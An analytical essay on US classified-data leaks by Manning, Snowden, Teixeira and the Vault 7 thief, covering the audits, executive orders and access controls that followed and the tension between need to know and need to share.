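Gates ordered two internal studies in August 2010. They found that units in the field relied too much on removable media, that responsibility for insider threats was unclear and that the Pentagon had limited means of detecting unusual behaviour on its classified networks. In *Joint Statement for the Record*, Teresa Takai, the Pentagon's chief information officer, and Ferguson (2011) told the Senate what the Pentagon was doing about these problems.

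Technicians disabled the ability to write to removable media on about 88% of SIPRNet machines. The Host Based Security System blocked writing on the machines that had it. On the others, technicians removed the disc drives or disc-writing software, or changed the computer's settings. About 12% of machines kept the ability, largely in war zones, where troops have to move data to allies' networks or to weapons. Those machines came under strict controls, such as designated kiosks where two people had to be present to copy anything. On machines with the Host Based Security System, a central office would see every write as it happened, along with every blocked attempt. Ferguson said forces could still work at the same speed, which, if true, suggests that unrestricted copying had done little to speed up their work.

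The Defense Department was replacing passwords with smart cards, because administering thousands of passwords was laborious and it was hard to work out who should have them. It planned to have every user log in with a card by 2013, and to require one on every SIPRNet web server by the middle of that year. A card verifies a user's identity but doesn't determine what that user should see. To control that, officials would have to assign roles to users and match those roles to information, which Takai said would take additional time.

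The NSA had written a module that picked out suspicious events from the logs computers already kept, and the Pentagon planned to try it that summer. Some intelligence agencies had much more capable commercial tools, but these were expensive even on small, uniform networks, and SIPRNet was large and varied. The Federation of American Scientists reported that Corin Stone of ODNI later wrote that the FBI and CIA had robust programmes for tracking what users opened, while some agencies "still lag behind".

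In late November 2010 the State Department cut off SIPRNet's access to Net-Centric Diplomacy, its cable database. The cables remained available on JWICS, the more restricted network for Top Secret material. Scientific American wrote that the change dramatically curtailed a kind of sharing meant to prevent another 9/11. Kennedy disagreed. He said that while the department was posting 250,000 cables to the database, it had sent 2.4 million through its other systems, and that those deliveries continued at the same rate.

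His figures show that the main channel stayed open, but the database had served different readers. Automatic delivery reaches people whose agency has described their needs in advance, while a search tool helps analysts whose needs nobody foresaw, and those analysts were the main reason for "need to share." Anyone who had SIPRNet but not JWICS could no longer search the database.

The State Department's idea for restoring some access was a website where cleared staff could search cables by keyword but see only details such as the subject line. Someone who found a promising cable would then request the text through their own agency. Much like the catalogue in Directive 501, this would have allowed discovery without access. It would also have made bulk theft far less rewarding, since a thief would get a list of titles rather than the cables themselves.

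If the database contains subject lines but not full text, a search will presumably miss a suspect mentioned only in passing in a cable headed "Visit of regional governor." Directive 501 at least required a description good enough to judge relevance. Kennedy also kept the rule that the receiving agency decides who gets the text, so the plan relied on other agencies to control access, which the Pentagon had just failed to do.

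### Executive Order 13587

By March 2011 a White House review was examining identity checks, data labelling, insider threats, and who should be in charge. President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 on 7 October 2011. It made the head of every agency that uses classified networks responsible for both sharing and safeguarding the information on them. Each head had to run a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, assess the agency's own compliance, and appoint a senior official to oversee both sharing and safeguarding. The order left existing duties to share in place.

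The order also set up bodies above the agencies. A steering committee would coordinate policy. The Defense Secretary and the director of the NSA would jointly develop technical safeguards for the networks. An Insider Threat Task Force under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence would write minimum standards, which the President issued in November 2012. The standards required agencies to monitor what users did on classified networks, train cleared staff to recognise warning signs, and combine information from security, counterintelligence, personnel and computer staff. The order barred these programmes from targeting disclosures that whistleblower law protects.

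Manning's case was also a failure to put warning signs together. Her superiors had been worried enough about her mental health to disable her weapon, her lawyer said, and she had been reprimanded in training over videos that mentioned classified material. Neither episode seems to have affected her clearance or her SIPRNet account, according to The Washington Times. Collins compared this with the warnings about Nidal Hasan before the Fort Hood shooting. Ferguson replied that supervisors had not been trained to recognise such signs, and that some were afraid to act because a troubled subordinate might reflect badly on them.

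An insider-threat office therefore needs the kind of information sharing that the 9/11 Commission wanted, but about the government's own employees. It is likely to face the same problems. Because distress is far more common than betrayal, most of the people it flags will be innocent, and supervisors may not report someone if they expect the report to end that person's career.

### The quarrel over need to share

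The political argument had begun within days of the first cables' release. Representative Mike Rogers, who was about to become chairman of the House intelligence committee, said in December 2010 that "the rush to share everything with everyone" had gone too far. Once he was chairman, he blamed need to share directly for the trouble with WikiLeaks, Federal News Network reported. Senator Feinstein partly agreed, saying that hundreds of thousands of people were receiving intelligence they did not need and that both need to know and need to share had to change. Senator Bond favored better auditing, with no cut in sharing.

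James Clapper, who had succeeded Blair as Director of National Intelligence, called the leak a "big yellow flag" that would have a chilling effect on the need to share, according to ASIS International's *WikiLeaks' Information-Sharing Fallout*. He said that, with so many leaks, "appropriate, reasonable compartmentalization" was the right course. Agencies had reason to notice his support for compartments because his job included widening access.

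Lieberman and Collins, who had written the 2004 act, held their hearing partly to resist this. Lieberman said critics of sharing were "putting an axe to a problem that requires a scalpel". Collins feared that each agency would go back to treating intelligence as its own property. The Markle Task Force, whose earlier work had shaped the 9/11 Commission's proposals, told the committee in writing that the government should build better controls on access and use while sharing more, not less.

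By then there was little evidence of a chill on sharing inside the government. Stone said people's attitudes had changed, but she could not point to a tangible effect. The official in charge of the Information Sharing Environment said state and local partners were worried but still cooperating. These witnesses all worked for agencies with a legal duty to share, which gave them a reason to sound reassuring. An unnamed intelligence official told Federal News Network that the "pendulum is swinging back" towards greater care.

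The two sides' positions were closer than their slogans implied. Rogers complained that people could open material unrelated to their work. Collins told the hearing that need to share must replace need to know, but she wanted to explore role-based access, in which people would see what their position required and need a supervisor's approval for the rest. This is essentially need to know, applied by software. She warned that roles drawn too narrowly would bring back the old barriers.

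Rogers made the stronger argument about this database. The successes that Lieberman and Collins credited to sharing were joint operations in Iraq and Afghanistan, a chemical supplier's tip to the FBI and the Zazi case, but neither senator linked any of them to Net-Centric Diplomacy. Nobody at the hearing described a soldier uncovering a plot by searching embassy cables. This doesn't show that sharing in general had gone too far, because the database lacked most of the controls the two commissions had wanted.

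### Would role-based access have stopped her?

Lieberman presumed that Manning could never have reached so much material under role-based access. Takai and Ferguson were more cautious, writing in their statement that the technology could keep a financial analyst out of intelligence files, but that a general intelligence analyst or operational planner would still need "enormous amounts of data" to do the job. Manning was an all-source analyst, which is close to the general intelligence analyst they described.

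A sensible need-to-know rule would have blocked only part of what Manning took. It would have kept a brigade analyst in Iraq away from the Guantánamo assessments and most of the cables, including the one about Iceland. It might have kept her out of the Afghan reports, though an analyst could argue that she needed them because bombing methods spread from one war to the other. It would not have kept her out of the Iraq incident reports, which were her daily work and made up more than half of the records she took.

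Monitoring would have had a similar weakness. A simple limit on volume would have caught the download of a quarter of a million cables in a few weeks, far more than anyone can read. But Manning's job included downloading incident reports in bulk, so an alarm might have gone off for every diligent analyst in the brigade. For those reports, the most effective control was probably the crudest, a computer that could not write to a disc.

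At the remaining kiosks, protection depends on the second person paying attention. Manning described a room where everyone sat at their workstations watching videos and writing discs, and a colleague there might well have stood beside her without asking what was on her disc.

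## Snowden and the NSA's limits on its administrators, 2013 to 2016

In June 2013, twenty months after Executive Order 13587 required agencies to guard against insiders, newspapers began publishing top-secret NSA documents. Edward Snowden, a 29-year-old contractor at the agency's centre in Hawaii, had copied them over the previous year. Like Manning, he had a valid clearance and a job that included moving large numbers of files. One of his tools was Wget, which she had used on the embassy cables. A colleague remembered him defending Manning.

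Manning was an analyst, and she took material that her own account could open. For most of the time he was copying files, Snowden was a system administrator, someone who maintains computers and networks for other people. Administrators are privileged users, with technical rights that ordinary users lack. Need to know is awkward to apply to them because they don't have to read reports to do their work, but they do have to be able to move, copy and repair the files that contain those reports.

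### How he gathered the files

The most detailed official account is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), which the committee released that December with many passages blacked out. It concluded that none of Snowden's methods for gathering files required advanced computer skills.

Snowden worked for Dell, which supplied administrators to the NSA. On 12 July 2012 he began mass downloads, at first with Wget and a similar program called DownThemAll. The Army court had treated Wget as unauthorised software in Manning's case, but the NSA kept both programs on its classified networks for administrators to use. Snowden gave them lists of web addresses and sometimes wrote short scripts to produce the lists. If an internal site had numbered pages, for example, a script could list them all. The programs downloaded everything they reached on the NSA's internal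 network and on other agencies' classified pages, whatever the subject.

He then used his administrator's rights to search his colleagues' personal drives on the network, and copied what interested him. According to the House Intelligence Committee, he also asked several co-workers for their security credentials, which gave access to files that his own did not. One of those co-workers later lost their clearance and resigned.

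Snowden first saved the files on his own network drive. When a fellow administrator noticed how much space they took up and asked what he was doing, he gave an answer that fitted his job. The NSA's alarms for unusual traffic did not go off either, because his job included moving large amounts of data between servers. Manning's job had given her similar cover.

He still had to get the files out of the building. The NSA recorded everything users did on ordinary desktop computers connected to its network, and Snowden knew it. In late August 2012 he asked for a desktop computer that served only to operate a virtual one. Many people at the site had one, so he needed no special approval. The committee said this opened a loophole, but officials redacted the explanation of how he used it. The committee's proposed remedies imply that he carried the files out on removable media, such as USB drives.

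In late March 2013 Snowden moved to another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, as an analyst of foreign networks. The new job gave him access to more documents, but his new desk lacked the machine he needed to copy files, so he drove twenty minutes back to his old office after hours. His new work gave him no reason to go there, and entry records might have exposed him if anyone had compared them with his job. In May he told his supervisor that he needed medical leave, then flew to Hong Kong. Booz Allen started looking for him on 3 June and reported him to the NSA's security office on 5 June, the day the first story appeared.

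### Objections to the committee's account

The committee published a short summary in September 2016, three months before the full text. Barton Gellman, who had reported on the documents for The Washington Post, immediately criticized it in *The House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Very Bad Snowden Report* (Gellman, 2016). He examined the six claims the committee had offered as proof that Snowden was a "serial exaggerator and fabricator", and called four of them false and a fifth hard to believe. For example, the committee had said that Snowden never earned the equivalent of a high school diploma. Gellman had seen the official record of the equivalency test, which Snowden passed in 2004 with 3,550 points when he needed 2,250. The committee had also said that shin splints ended his Army training, but the Army's diagnosis was stress fractures in both shins.

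Gellman was one of four journalists Snowden had given documents to, as he disclosed near the start of his essay. His evidence on the diploma and the injury is specific enough to outweigh his interest in the case. The Intercept noted that the full text of the review also included some contrary evidence missing from the summary, such as a footnote about the diploma. Snowden said the review was full of obvious falsehoods and, according to Common Dreams' *House Intel Report Accidentally Exonerating, Says Snowden* (2016), thought that it cleared him by accident.

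The committee's method was also weak in places. To avoid interfering with a future trial, its staff did not interview Snowden or his co-workers. They spoke instead to officials who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers, so accounts of what Snowden told his colleagues passed through several people before reaching the committee. The charge about credentials was also secondhand, and Snowden had said publicly in January 2014 that he never stole passwords or tricked his colleagues.

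The account of the downloads is better supported, because it draws on the NSA's own reconstruction of activity on its networks. Gellman did not address that part. The account also weakens Snowden's claim that his "breaking point" was James Clapper's testimony to Congress in March 2013, because the mass downloads had begun eight months earlier. The House Intelligence Committee pointed instead to a quarrel with managers over a faulty software update, a few weeks before the first download. Clapper's testimony could not have started the copying, but the timing does not prove that the quarrel did.

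### Documents touched, removed and published

The committee's figure of 1.5 million is for documents that Snowden removed from two classified networks. By August 2016, journalists had published or referred to less than a tenth of one percent of them, or fewer than 1,500. Reports that Snowden "leaked 1.5 million documents" confuse the number he removed with the number made public. The number he gave to journalists lies between the two, but outsiders do not know what it is.

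Even the number of documents Snowden removed is an estimate. Keith Alexander, then director of the NSA, said the agency could count only "what he touched, what he may have downloaded", according to Gellman. Michael Flynn, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said officials assumed Snowden took every document he could reach. A reliable audit trail of copying would have made that assumption unnecessary.

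The uncertainty affects any estimate of the harm. The Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million documents as a precaution and by June 2016 had identified 13 high-risk issues, eight of which concerned military capabilities. The House Intelligence Committee said that American troops would be at greater risk in a future conflict if Russia or China had the material. Snowden says he has not given the whole collection to anyone. The intelligence agencies had assessed only a small subset of the documents. The committee did report definite harm, including hundreds of millions of dollars already spent repairing the damage and the loss of some intelligence sources, but officials blacked out most of the examples.

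### Did wider sharing make the theft possible?

Manning's leak of the cables gave critics of "need to share" a strong case. Snowden's larger theft supports them less clearly, because he reached the files by several routes, and only some of those depended on sharing between agencies.

| How he reached the files | Did it depend on sharing between agencies? |
|---|---|
| Downloading other agencies' pages on JWICS | Yes |
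| Downloading the NSA's own internal pages | No, although it depended on wide access inside the NSA |
| Searching colleagues' personal drives | No, he used his rights as an administrator |
| Using colleagues' credentials | Only where those colleagues could open other agencies' files |
| Reading files as an analyst from March 2013 | No, the new job gave him more access to NSA networks |

JWICS serves all the intelligence agencies, and the rules that let them see one another's files applied there. Sharing increased the number of documents Snowden took. Besides the 1.5 million, he downloaded 374,000 blank documents from an Army message system, which shows that his programs reached well beyond the NSA. The House Intelligence Committee did not publish how many documents came from JWICS and how many from the NSA's internal network, so outsiders cannot work out the proportion.

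The files that caused the public argument, however, described the NSA's own surveillance programmes, so Snowden could still have reached them if every agency had kept its documents to itself. His technical rights also did not depend on any sharing policy, since somebody has to run the servers. In an earlier posting he had tried to get information about the war in Iraq that his job did not require, and an ordinary access rule had stopped him. Later, as an administrator, he could get around such rules with a script and a colleague's credentials.

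Poor information sharing between agencies may even have helped Snowden. He had worked for the CIA until 2009, and his supervisors there had repeatedly counselled him about his behaviour. NSA security staff found nothing against him in the intelligence agencies' shared clearance database, and the system did not alert them when an entry was added later. The next year the CIA refused him access to its information because of an entry in that database, but the NSA still accepted his clearance. Investigators who renewed his clearance in 2011 never spoke to his CIA supervisors. The committee could not say whether the NSA would have acted differently if it had known. Still, this was the kind of failure to share information that the 9/11 Commission had described, in this case about an insider.

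The NSA itself complained about sharing in a 2016 reply to auditors. Its chief information officer, Gregory Smithberger, listed "need to share versus need to know" among policy changes that had completely altered how the agency's computer systems had to work. He was explaining why security improvements were slow and difficult, and did not claim that sharing had given Snowden his access. His point supports a more modest criticism of sharing, that opening systems to other agencies took technical staff and attention that the NSA also needed for its defences.

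The House Intelligence Committee named three changes that would have greatly reduced or stopped the theft. The NSA could have automatically detected misuse of programs like Wget, disabled removable media on the machines of people who didn't need it, and required two people for any transfer to removable media. None of these changes would have cut off another agency's access to a database.

### Secure the Net

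The NSA began a programme called Secure the Net in June 2013. It eventually had 40 measures in three groups, which tightened controls on computer systems, tightened controls on data and increased oversight of staff. The agency's director wanted them all finished by June 2015. That month, the NSA told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34.

Congress then asked the Defense Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, to check. The auditors chose seven measures that limited or monitored privileged users, and visited four sites between January and July 2016. They reported their results in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The report was secret until June 2017, when a freedom of information request brought out a version with many passages blacked out, as Government Executive (2017) reported.

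| Measure | What it was for | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| A new model for system administration | Sorting administrators into tiers, so that each has only the rights their tasks require | Carried out |
| A count of system administrators | Finding people with rights they did not need, and removing those rights | Carried out |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Making sure nobody is alone with the servers | Partly carried out |
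| Two-stage authentication for administrators | Requiring a second proof of identity, so that a borrowed password is not enough | Partly carried out |
| Technology to oversee privileged users | Monitoring what administrators do with their rights | Fell short |
| Fewer privileged users | Reducing the number of people who could do what Snowden did | Fell short |
| Fewer data-transfer agents | Reducing the number of people allowed to use removable media | Fell short |

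The NSA had only partly implemented two-person access. At three of the four sites, the auditors found unlocked server racks inside the controlled rooms, and the agency had no guidance on managing the keys. Requiring a second person at the door gives much less protection if anyone inside can open the equipment.

The NSA had not extended two-stage authentication to all its high-risk administrators. Officials admitted they had used no formal process to decide which of the middle tier to include in the first round. The monitoring technology also covered only some privileged users. An administrator it missed might have been able to do much of what Snowden did without leaving a record that anyone reviewed.

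These seven measures did not include the two-person check on copying to removable media, the control the committee thought would have stopped Snowden. Having fewer data-transfer agents would have helped with the same problem, because they were authorised to carry data on and off the network.

### Why the missing counts mattered

Before the programme began, the NSA did not know how many privileged users it had. Officials had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet, which they no longer had when the auditors asked for it. In June 2013 they nonetheless gave the Office of the Director of National Intelligence a number. They then withdrew some users' privileged access, made them reapply by email and reported the reduction complete in July. They did not make the remaining privileged users reapply at that point.

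The NSA also lacked a reliable count of its data-transfer agents. It had kept that list by hand too, and the file had become corrupted in the months before the theft came to light. Officials estimated the number, but acknowledged that they had nothing to support the estimate. In early 2014 they made everyone who wanted to use removable media apply again. They counted the requests, found fewer than they had estimated and reported the measure complete. The number of approved agents then rose throughout the following year, as did the number of privileged users.

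Officials redacted the real figures, but an invented example shows the problem. Suppose an agency guesses that it has 1,000 privileged users, makes every user reapply, and approves 700. It can report a 30% cut, but if it actually started with 600, it has added 100 people. According to the Defense Department Inspector General, the NSA should have used its new count as the baseline for reductions, but instead used it as proof of a reduction.

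Without a reliable list of its administrators, an agency also can't tell whether its monitoring software covers all of them, quickly identify who could have committed a theft, or decide how many it needs. The auditors recommended that the NSA regularly compare the number of administrators with what its mission required. They did not say that every increase was wrong, and a growing network may well require more staff.

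The NSA cited urgency in its defence. A deputy chief information officer said the agency had cared more about acting than about assessing specific risks first. Smithberger asked the auditors to change their sentence and suggested words such as "tactical" and "reactionary". They agreed that the description was fair but kept their own wording. The deputy also said that the new procedure for data-transfer agents was meant to improve vetting, not to reduce the number of agents. Better vetting is a reasonable goal, but the measure was called a reduction, and the agency had reported it to Congress as complete. The Defense Department Inspector General found that officials had sometimes declared their work finished before writing the internal reports describing it.

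### The follow-up of December 2017

The auditors returned for a wider review of the agency's networks, which also covered a second programme, Secure the Enterprise, begun in 2015. Officials blacked out nearly all the findings of the Defense Department Inspector General's *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017) before releasing it, but most of the recommendations are readable. They suggest that the NSA still lacked a full count of its own equipment. The auditors asked it to identify every device connected to its networks, establish the number and location of all its enclaves (groups of devices separated from the rest of the network) and find any desktop computers on which it was not monitoring users. They also asked the agency's director to check whether the measures it had reported as complete had met their goals.

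The NSA wrote "agree" beside all ten recommendations, but the auditors classed only two as resolved, meaning that the agency had agreed to adequate action. They classed the other eight as unresolved, so they evidently thought many of the agency's promises did not go far enough. They closed none of the ten.

In a letter of November 2017, Admiral Michael Rogers, then the NSA's director, accepted that the agency had lacked a prioritised strategy, had not fully carried out its plans, had weak internal controls and had failed to set up adequate physical inspections. The agency partly disputed the evidence on inspections. The auditors had found a fall in one kind of random check at its buildings, but the NSA replied that they had left out another kind and that the total had gone up.

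The NSA also attributed some of the disorder to divided control of its networks. Until August 2016 its chief information officer had directly controlled only some of them, while other directorates ran their own. Rogers had since put all of them under one official, and expected the improvements to be complete by mid-2018. In July 2018, the NSA's inspector general publicly reported that the agency's security was still inadequate (Ackerman, 2018, *NSA Watchdog*). Five years after the theft, the NSA had still not finished securing itself against its own administrators, despite its expert staff, large budget and close attention from Congress.

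### What the disclosures changed

The first story, on 5 June 2013, revealed a secret court order that required the telephone company Verizon to give the NSA records of whom millions of its customers called, when and for how long. The next stories described PRISM, a programme for obtaining foreigners' messages from American internet companies.

Secrecy had protected these programmes from legal challenge as well as from foreign spies. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a case against the law behind PRISM because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had collected, or certainly would collect, their messages. After the Verizon order became public, the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, could show that its records were being taken. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Congress had never authorised collection on that scale. The next month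 Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. The phone companies kept the records, and the government could request those on specific targets with a court's approval. The Century Foundation, a think tank, headlined its commentary on the bill "House Passes USA (Slightly More) Freedom Act", which suggests some reformers thought it was limited. The law behind PRISM survived, and Congress renewed it in 2018.

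In January 2014 President Obama issued a directive that also limited the surveillance of foreigners. Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and others decided to encrypt the links between their data centres after Gellman and a colleague revealed that the NSA was breaking into them. Gellman asked whether this counts as damage, since the agency now probably had to approach the companies openly and use legal process. The House committee cited Obama's directive in a footnote to its chapter on damage, so it may have counted that reform as a loss, but officials blacked out the surrounding text.

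The committee replied that Snowden should have complained through official channels. It found no evidence that he had raised concerns with more than ten NSA officials, as he claimed. In April 2013, after he had begun taking files, he did ask the agency's lawyers whether an executive order ranked equally with a statute. The committee said that the law and Defense Department rules would have protected him, but conceded that the main whistleblower law for intelligence staff did not explicitly forbid reprisals. The congressional committees he could have gone to already oversaw the programmes, so a complaint might have reached people who knew about the phone records and approved, while the courts and the public remained unaware of them.

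By September 2016, human rights groups were asking for a pardon for Snowden, and the House committee's members had written to the President to oppose one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Snowden Aftermath* (2016). Both sides had a valid point, partly because they were talking about different documents. The public benefit came from the small number of files that journalists published, and the Verizon order alone accounted for much of the legal effect. Most of the possible military harm came from the rest, and the committee said the vast majority of what Snowden took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy.

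Limits on privileged users therefore affect the second group much more than the first. A two-person rule for removable media would probably have prevented a theft of 1.5 million documents, but a cleared person can still print one court order or describe it to a reporter. Snowden might not have found the order, though, without searching as widely as he did.

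## The Discord leak of 2023 and the 2025 order to open government data

By 2023 American agencies had spent more than a decade building insider-threat programmes and trying to limit what their administrators could do. That April, reporters found hundreds of pages of classified documents on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. The documents ranged from disagreements with allies to tactical positions in Ukraine, and according to Time they had been on Discord for more than a month before reporters noticed them.

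The FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old airman first class in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, on 13 April. Manning and Snowden had both wanted the public to see some of what they took, but Teixeira shared his documents in a small private chatroom, seemingly to impress his friends. The documents became public because another member copied some of them to a larger forum.

### What Teixeira's job let him read

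Teixeira was a technician who helped maintain computers and networks for the 102nd Intelligence Wing at Otis Air National Guard Base on Cape Cod. The job came with a Top Secret clearance and access to JWICS. The Air Force inspector general, who later investigated the unit, accepted that Teixeira needed this access for maintenance. He did not need to read the intelligence reports on JWICS, but his user account let him.

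At first Jack Teixeira typed out what he had read and posted the text. According to an FBI affidavit, he then worried about being caught doing this at work, so he took printed documents home to photograph. Using paper let him avoid the restrictions that the Pentagon had spent years placing on CDs and USB drives.

The inspector general found that a three-person crew ran the night shift at Otis and that its members sometimes worked alone for hours. The unit had no rules about what they could print and no way to monitor print jobs, so anyone on the shift could have printed many reports without being noticed.

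Prosecutors dated the first disclosures to about January 2022, some fifteen months before the arrest. The FBI traced Teixeira only after the documents had become public, partly through Discord's billing records. An agency that logged what he opened then confirmed that he had viewed one of the leaked documents about a day before it appeared elsewhere online. The logs helped to identify him afterwards, but nobody had used them to stop him.

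### What his colleagues saw

In December 2023, the inspector general reported in the U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit* that Teixeira alone was responsible for the leak, but that members of his unit had "enabled" it by failing to supervise his access properly. They had not taken proper action after at least four security incidents, according to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*.

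Prosecutors had already shown the court memos in which his superiors recorded three occasions:

- In September 2022 a colleague saw him take notes on classified intelligence and put them in his pocket. His superiors told him to stop taking notes.
- In October he asked very specific questions at an intelligence briefing, and his superiors told him to stop his "deep dives" into classified material.
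- In late January 2023 a master sergeant saw him at a JWICS computer, reading intelligence that had nothing to do with his job.

He kept his access after each of these. His supervisors did not know that he was posting anything, so they saw only a technician who was too curious about intelligence. The unit had also encouraged that curiosity by inviting support staff to weekly intelligence briefings, under the slogan "know your why", so that they would understand why their work mattered. The inspector general thought the briefings potentially improper because they gave technicians more secret information than they needed and made it harder for a colleague to challenge anyone's need to know.

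A few people knew more about Teixeira's behaviour and deliberately kept the details from security officials, who they feared might overreact. In 2011, officials had told the Senate much the same about Manning's supervisors. The inspector general judged that if one of the people who knew about Teixeira had spoken up, the disclosures would have been shorter "by several months", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*. The dates support this judgment, since seven months passed between the September incident and the arrest, and the photographs of documents came from the last few of those months. But Teixeira had already been posting for about eight months when anyone saw him with the notes, so better reporting would have shortened the leak but not prevented it.

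### The penalties

The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, for dereliction of duty. It fired some and gave others administrative punishments, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). Colonel Sean Riley lost command of the wing. Colonel Enrique Dovalo, who commanded the intelligence group within it, received administrative action over the unit's culture and its compliance with policy. The Air Force also reassigned the group's mission to other units, which still had it eight months later.

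Teixeira first pleaded not guilty, then admitted six counts of wilfully retaining and transmitting national defence information. In November 2024 a federal judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

The punishments in the unit changed the incentives that had kept people quiet. A sergeant who doubts a colleague now has to weigh that colleague's career against their own. That should lead to more reports, but many will be about people who are merely nosy, and someone will have to sort through them.

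### Were the rules at fault, or their enforcement?

Most of the rules that would have stopped Teixeira already existed, but they were not equally clear.

| Safeguard | The rule in 2022 | What happened at Otis |
|---|---|---|
| Need to know | Applied to all classified material, but official guidance defined it inconsistently | The unit briefed technicians on intelligence, and Teixeira went on reading it after two warnings |
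| Reporting of security concerns | Staff had a duty to report, but the guidance was inconsistent | People who knew of the incidents did not pass on the full details |
| Supervision of secure areas | Commanders had a duty to inspect | Night-shift staff worked alone for hours |
| Control of printing | The unit had none | Nobody monitored print jobs |

The Defense Department's response also suggests that the problem was enforcement. Days after the arrest, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a 45-day review of security across the department. The Department of Defense (2023) told all its components to check by 2 May that they were following existing policy, which required each of them to have a Top Secret control officer and to record the receipt, copying and transfer of Top Secret material.

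Clark (2023) reported in *Austin directs DOD components to reinforce classified safeguards following security review* that Austin approved the review's first findings in July and gave the components a series of tasks, including appointing Top Secret control officers. Department policy had already required these officers before the leak, so announcing their appointment as a remedy suggests that many offices had ignored the requirement.

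Officials disputed that enforcement was the only problem. The review found no single point of failure, but the Pentagon said that some of its policies were ambiguous and that offices had applied them inconsistently, according to Lincoln Daily News. The review examined policy across the department rather than Teixeira's case, so it is only indirect evidence about Otis, but the inspector general's findings agree with it. A supervisor can hardly enforce need to know if the guidance does not make clear whether a technician with a JWICS account may read what is on JWICS.

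Some of Austin's other measures would have helped more than others. He wanted equipment to detect electronic devices in secure rooms, Federal News Network reported, but Teixeira photographed his documents at home. According to PBS, he also ordered all secure rooms to meet the intelligence agencies' standards for oversight and tracking, which might have exposed the unsupervised night shift. The most relevant proposal was a joint office to oversee the monitoring of users across the department's networks. A defence official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the same monitoring could serve both the teams looking for insider threats and the people who decide on need-to-know access. Software that compared Teixeira's reading with his job could have raised the alarm even if no colleague was willing to report him.

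Austin told the under secretary for intelligence and the department's chief information officer to tighten access to classified data in phases by 28 August 2023, and he gave officials 90 days to plan the joint office. More than three years later, in November 2026, officials introduced a system to make the department's growing volume of classified material easier to manage, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

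### The CIA's hacking tools

An earlier theft at the CIA shows what happens when the rules are missing. On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had the agency's hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) described the theft as the largest data loss in the agency's history. According to IOL, Senator Ron Wyden of the Senate Intelligence Committee obtained an incomplete, censored copy of the report from the Justice Department and released it in 2020.

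The tools were on a network that programmers in the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence used to write software. Most of the sensitive tools were not in compartments. Users shared administrator passwords and could open old data indefinitely. The network had no effective controls on removable media and no monitoring of users, but the task force acknowledged that it had met every agency requirement at the time. An official had praised the CIA's tracking of what its users opened in 2011, but that tracking covered only the main network. The agency had let individual offices run their own systems, for the sake of speed, and decide how strictly to police themselves.

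As a result, the CIA learned of the theft from WikiLeaks about a year after it happened. It could only estimate that an employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data. The task force admitted that if the thief had given the files to a foreign government instead of a publisher, the agency might still not have known. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the theft. He is now serving 40 years for that and other crimes.

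The programmers kept the finished versions of their tools in a better-protected folder called Gold, and the task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have it. This is some evidence that narrower access within a network can protect the most valuable material even when the rest is lost, though Gold's size of several terabytes also made it harder to copy. The task force recommended strict need to know for hacking tools, separating knowledge and people as well as files.

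### Executive Order 14243

Two years after Teixeira's arrest, the White House moved to widen access to government records instead of tightening it, though only for unclassified material. In *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, issued on 20 March 2025, Trump (2025) told agency heads to give designated federal officials "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records, data, software systems" and computer systems. The stated purpose was to find and eliminate waste, fraud and abuse.

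The order has four main parts:

1. Agencies must allow officials to share and combine unclassified records, both within an agency and between agencies.
2. Agency heads had 30 days to remove or change internal guidance that stood in the way.
3. The federal government must get "unfettered access" to data from every state programme that receives federal money, including data held in other organisations' databases.
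4. Agencies must review whether their policies classify more material than national security requires.

The order therefore doesn't cover classified reports like those Teixeira took, except in its review of policy. But unclassified data includes information that isn't public, such as medical claims, benefit payments, tax records and home addresses, most of which people gave to one office for one purpose.

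The argument for sharing agency records is sound but limited. One agency may keep paying benefits to someone another agency has recorded as dead, and neither can tell unless they compare files. In its *Fact Sheet* (2025), the White House presented the order as a way to find such waste. The 9/11 Commission made the same argument about facts scattered across agencies.

The 9/11 Commission and Congress, however, had paired wider access with audits and with controls on each piece of data. The 2025 order adds neither, although older laws still require agencies to protect their systems. Most of the order's instructions apply only as far as the law allows, so the Privacy Act of 1974 remains in force. That act has a need-to-know rule for personal records, which lets staff see a record if they need it for their work. An agency generally can't pass a record to another agency without the person's consent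 unless a listed exception applies. How far the order reaches depends largely on how broadly officials read those exceptions.

The watchdog group POGO argued that the order went against good practice in data security and served the administration's deportation plans at the expense of privacy. Several states, led by California, sued over the transfer to immigration authorities of records from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Supporters want to make the order permanent, and in December 2025 Representative Erin Houchin introduced a bill, *H.R. 6749* (2025), to write it into law.

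### The allegations about Social Security data

The most serious accusation about the security of shared data came in August 2025 from Charles Borges, then chief data officer of the Social Security Administration. In a whistleblower complaint, he alleged that staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team, had copied the agency's main database to a cloud server that lacked independent security monitoring. The database includes the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of more than 300 million people.

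Borges did not claim that anyone had broken into the copy or misused it. The agency replied that it kept the data in a long-standing environment walled off from the internet and knew of no compromise. His complaint remains an allegation, and the two accounts differ mainly on who was monitoring the server. If he is right, the case repeats a danger that Manning and Snowden had already demonstrated, which is that the controls and audit trail on the original data do not protect a copy.

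### Criminal case files for intelligence agencies

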